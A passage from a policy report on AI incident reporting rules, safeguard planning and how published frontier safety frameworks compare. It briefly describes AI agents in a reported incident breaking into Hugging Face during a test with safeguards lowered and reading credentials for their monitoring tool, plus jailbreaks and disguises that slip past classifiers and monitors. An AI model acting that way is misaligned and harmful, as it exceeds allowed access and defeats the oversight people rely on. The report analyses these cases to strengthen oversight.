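The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must report data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that did happen. OpenAI's message board was a near miss in May, and on its own it would not have required a report.

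CSET's researchers want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity, which would warn authorities while they still have time to act. Arnold and Llerena would instead choose events by how much the public or the government could learn from them. They would include anything unexpected, signs of advanced ability in areas like hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security. This rule would have covered the message board in May without requiring anyone to first prove deception or loss of control.

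Slow, widespread harm is harder for reporting rules to cover. The EU rules can cover a single grave case, since the Code's 15-day category includes serious harm to mental health. If a developer had good reason to suspect that its chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, it would have ten days to report the death. California's definition would probably not cover that case, because one death does not count as a catastrophe under it and the chatbot was neither stolen nor out of control.

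Neither definition fits well when a chatbot makes a million people slightly more isolated. No single user may have suffered serious harm, and the incident has no specific date. Sidhu and colleagues note that this is partly why some researchers favour reporting all incidents. Regular reports on trends, such as the share of conversations that show signs of a crisis, would probably work better here than reports of individual incidents.

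### How much regulators can handle

Wider definitions of an incident mean more reports for officials to read. Suppose 12 developers each report 20 near misses a month and an official spends two hours on each. The work would take 480 hours a month, or about three full-time staff, which a government can afford. If each developer instead reported 20,000 conversations that had gone somewhat wrong, spending two hours on each would take about 3,000 staff. Regulators could therefore manage a broad duty to report unusual behaviour by agents, but not a duty to report every bad answer.

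The Commission's workload also depends on how many companies the Code covers. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Recruiting them is hard because AI companies compete for the same specialists.

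Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the reporting burden by requiring only a light report for most events, perhaps as part of a periodic summary, and a detailed report for serious ones. If an urgent report would distract the people containing an incident, a simple notice could come first and the details later. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, likewise treats how incident reports are sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

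### Confidentiality and the fear of lawsuits

A company can be more candid in a confidential report. It may describe an unfixed weakness that would help attackers if made public, or reveal how its models work. But other developers, and the companies their agents might attack, cannot learn from a report they never see. KQED contrasts this confidentiality with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. Arnold and Llerena add that outside experts contributed much to the analysis of the Hugging Face incident because they could discuss it publicly.

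Authorities can resolve much of this conflict by disclosing reports in stages. They could share a report with other regulators and exposed companies immediately, then publish a version without trade secrets after the developer has fixed the weakness. Some state laws would need to change first, since they restrict how officials can share what they learn about companies' internal use of models.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Code's signatories and the Commission agree that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also says that SB 53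 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so another developer might conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

That conclusion would be risky, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Immunity for any company that reports would go too far, because a careless developer could escape responsibility by filing a report. A narrower rule could bar courts from using the report as evidence but let prosecutors prove the same facts from other records. Companies would lose less by being frank, and victims could still sue.

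Voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents for only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, even though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. An authority with investigative powers could have asked about both.

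### What reports achieve

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether reporting an AI incident to an authority makes a repeat less likely. In the press reports that Popchanovska and colleagues classified, at most about a quarter of cases led to a restriction or withdrawal. However, press reports cannot show what a confidential report to a regulator would have changed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information does not reduce risk unless somebody analyses it and organisations change what they do.

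California's rules do little to show whether that happens. Neither the developer's report nor the annual summary has to mention corrections. The Code is better designed in this respect, because an incident counts as resolved only once the company has adopted corrective measures. Until then, the company must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks, so the office can see whether the fault is still there.

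## A worked plan, and how published company plans compare

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent to five million users. The agent can change files, run programs and use any passwords its users give it. The table sets out the core of the developer's plan. All the figures are invented, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Safeguard | Owner | Trigger | Action | Time limit | Test | Measure | Result that halts the release |
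|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User guardrails | Head of safeguards | Classifier flags a request, or an account shows a suspicious pattern | Send the request to a weaker model; alert a reviewer to the pattern | Before the agent's next action | Outside experts attack the guardrails for 1,000 hours | Hours to a universal jailbreak; share of harmless requests flagged | A universal jailbreak within 100 hours |
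| Human oversight | Head of agent operations | Alert from a guardrail or monitor | Reviewer stops the run or lets it continue | 5 minutes, then the run pauses by itself | 200 harmless imitations of dangerous runs, planted in a pilot | Share of planted runs stopped; share of harmless runs stopped | Fewer than 150 of the 200 stopped |
| Incident response | Head of security | A reviewer's stop, or a report of harm from outside | Cut off access, warn victims, fix the cause, report to authorities | 30 minutes to contain; 24 hours to warn victims | Unannounced drills, some at night | Time to containment; copies of the agent still running | A drill overruns or misses a running copy |

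The agent also asks users to approve irreversible actions, but the plan does not count on this to reduce risk. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the developer cannot assume its own users would do much better.

The limit of 150 allows for chance variation. A team that really stops 80% of harmful runs would fail the test about 3% of the time, and one that stops only 70% would pass about 7% of the time.

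The 100-hour guardrail limit is demanding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have failed it, because the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal cyber jailbreak for the model in six hours. A developer that thinks 100 hours is unrealistic can choose a lower figure, but it should do so before the test so that it isn't tempted to choose whatever figure its model has just achieved.

### How one safeguard hands over to the next

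The plan also has to say what happens between the rows. A serious case might run like this:

1. At 02:10, the classifier flags a request for a program that collects stored passwords. The account is two days old and has asked for similar programs aimed at nine unrelated companies, so the system alerts a reviewer and attaches the original log.
2. At 02:15, nobody has answered, and the run pauses by itself.
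3. At 02:19, a reviewer opens the alert and sees that an earlier run has already copied a file from a hospital's server. The reviewer stops every run on the account.
4. The stop automatically opens an incident and pages a security engineer.
5. By 02:40, the engineer has cancelled the agent's access keys and called the hospital.
6. Over the next week, the team works out why the guardrail missed the earlier run and adds that case to its tests.

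The fourth step uses an automatic rule, so the reviewer does not have to decide whether the event is serious enough to count as an incident. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make that decision on 27 June 2026 and let the hacking test continue. The rule takes relatively little staff time. If reviewers stop 30 runs a day and an engineer needs 15 minutes to sort each one, that is seven and a half hours of work a day.

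Some failures begin without a harmful request. An agent might misread an instruction and start deleting a customer's backups. The guardrail then has nothing to flag, so a monitor has to raise the alert, and the case continues from the second step.

The developer must also have enough reviewers. If 300 alerts arrive each day and each takes ten minutes, two people on duty around the clock would slowly fall behind, because they can handle only 288. Keeping four people on duty would take 12 eight-hour shifts a day. Three shifts would keep only one person on duty, so a developer that pays for three could not keep a promise to respond within five minutes.

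The head of security decides when to restart a suspended agent, because the product team loses customers every hour it is down.

### Why three safeguards may protect less than they seem to

If each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful cases and the misses are independent, all three miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. If half of each safeguard's misses instead come from one shared cause that disables all three, such as someone switching them off for a test, that cause alone lets through 5% of harmful cases. The other misses rarely coincide and add only about 0.01 percentage points. All three safeguards therefore miss about 5% of harmful cases, fifty times more than if their misses were independent.

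| Share of each safeguard's misses that come from the shared cause | Harmful cases that all three miss | Number per 10,000 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 107 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 501 |

Each safeguard misses 10% in every row. A company that tests its safeguards one at a time would therefore get the same three results in every row, so it could not tell which row applied to it.

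The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. In the last row, halving the misses unique to each safeguard, or adding a fourth safeguard that the same cause disables, would leave the total at about 5%. A much cruder measure that still works when the shared cause occurs, such as a network block that stops only half of the harmful cases, would cut the total to 2.5%.

In the Hugging Face incident, a single hacking test weakened several safeguards. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. The test also made alerts about hacking easy to dismiss, and the agents later read credentials for the monitoring tool.

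The invented developer should therefore list what its safeguards have in common. If the monitor, the reviewers and the security team all rely on one log, agents should pause when the log fails. If the classifier and the monitor are versions of the same model, one method of disguise may get past both. Anyone who switches off a safeguard for a test should first cut the agent's internet access and name someone outside the test who can end it. The developer should also run some drills with one safeguard disabled to check whether the others still work.

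### How published plans score

Published company plans contain few commitments as specific as those in the first table. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. In the table below, "risk treatment" covers security, safeguards and monitoring, while "governance" covers who decides, who audits and what happens in an incident.

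| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |
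| Median | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies its rivals' best answer to each criterion. It would score three times the median, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments that others have already made.

The grades measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The graders work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They took their criteria from the earlier work by Campos and colleagues, some of whom are also graders. Other rankings that count research and model documentation place Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

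Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures. They marked it down because version 2.2 of its policy said the company "will develop" procedures for pausing training, responding to model theft and handling severe jailbreaks, instead of describing existing ones. The policy also gave few details of what staff would do and did not mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, largely because it committed to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among five companies that scored 10% or less.

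No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. So if all twelve plans were laid out like the invented developer's table, the last column would be nearly empty for guardrails in each one.

METR's *Common Elements* compares twelve company policies and identifies nine recurring elements. Incident response is not one of them, which points to a similar gap. All twelve policies include "accountability", but this means oversight of how the company follows its policy, not a person's ability to stop an agent. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development.

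METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) comes closer to a complete plan. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons, the developer must confirm that thousands of hours of attacks produce no universal jailbreak. For dangerous hacking ability, which matters more for a coding agent, the developer must use identity checks and monitoring, but refusals and filters need only be "best-effort".

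The template's section on incident readiness is almost entirely about finding, recording and reporting incidents. It sets deadlines for telling the authorities but none for containing the harm. It makes an executive such as the head of research or product responsible for the response, although that person has the most to lose from a long suspension. METR warns that the template's mitigations may be insufficient and does not present the template as an ideal.

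### What the companies have changed since

The third version of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

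Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. If its safeguards differ from those described in a report, it must track the difference and disclose it if noteworthy. This would help outsiders learn that a safeguard had lapsed, though only after the fact.

Anthropic's policy no longer includes the promise to develop incident procedures among its governance commitments, though the company may still have them. Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents, and California requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents. A reader who wants the whole plan now has to check more than one document.

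OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties and describes an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff use the plan to decide whether an event is an incident, rank its severity, contain it, find the root cause and check whether the law requires a report.

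OpenAI's description, published in May, goes further than Anthropic's earlier promise, but it gives no time limit for any step before the legal reporting deadlines and does not name who can halt a model. The July incident showed that it also leaves out how anyone would recognise an incident, which has to happen before the procedure for ranking incidents is of much use.

Google DeepMind's plan became vaguer between version 2.0 and version 3.0, released in September 2025. Version 2.0 named three internal councils responsible for decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The newer version also lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues note that such changes may reflect learning, but that outsiders cannot tell without an explanation. Anthropic also scaled back its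 plan, but explained why at length.

### Who checks that a company follows its plan

A board can overrule managers if it hears about a problem in time. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse a release decision. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this. But OpenAI's managers can decide without waiting for the internal group that advises them on safety. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report and then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

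Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, in which employees independent of the project check whether its controls work. Outside audits are more common but often narrow. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For the invented developer, a procedural review would check whether the company planted 200 harmful runs. In a review of outcomes, the auditor would plant its own runs and count how many the company's reviewers stopped. This would be much more informative, because a company can follow its procedure perfectly with test cases that are too easy.

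Outside reviewers also need the freedom to publish. None of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point because it lets reviewers of its risk reports publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. But an outside review is compulsory in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The other is when the trust requests a review, which may stay private.

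METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore could not examine most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

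An outside test can also confirm a danger without showing whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. In December, after the release, the AI Security Institute found that its tests supported the rating. It ran those tests with the safeguards switched off, so they could not show whether OpenAI had been right to consider the model safe enough to sell.

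Regulators have powers that auditors lack, but they need commitments precise enough to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, the wording had changed to "may notify", so the company would not be breaking a promise if it didn't.

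### Detailed mandatory plans or flexible ones

One argument for firm, detailed commitments is that if a company may not train a more capable model until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build them. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, lists creating this incentive as one of their original goals. A requirement that bound every developer would also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, since a careful company would no longer fall behind by pausing. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies govern all the relevant developers.

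The case for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which thresholds and safeguards are right. A company tied to a badly chosen test may focus on passing it, or interpret the result generously to avoid a pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's flexible approach partly because it should produce the evidence needed to write better rules, as long as the government can verify what companies disclose.

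The disagreement is easier to settle for some parts of a plan than for others. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because AI companies have not adopted practices they could copy from banks and nuclear plants, such as risk committees and internal audits. Risk analysis may be weak because good methods for estimating the danger of a frontier model do not exist yet. Their scores fit this reading, since a plan that copied its rivals' best answers would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis.

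Lawmakers could therefore already require every developer to name who can stop a model, run unannounced shutdown drills, know where every copy is running, and let an outsider plant test cases. None of these duties depends on a theory of how dangerous the model is. The level of hacking ability that should halt a release is much harder to write into law, so a company could choose its own limit, provided it publishes the limit before testing and explains any later change.
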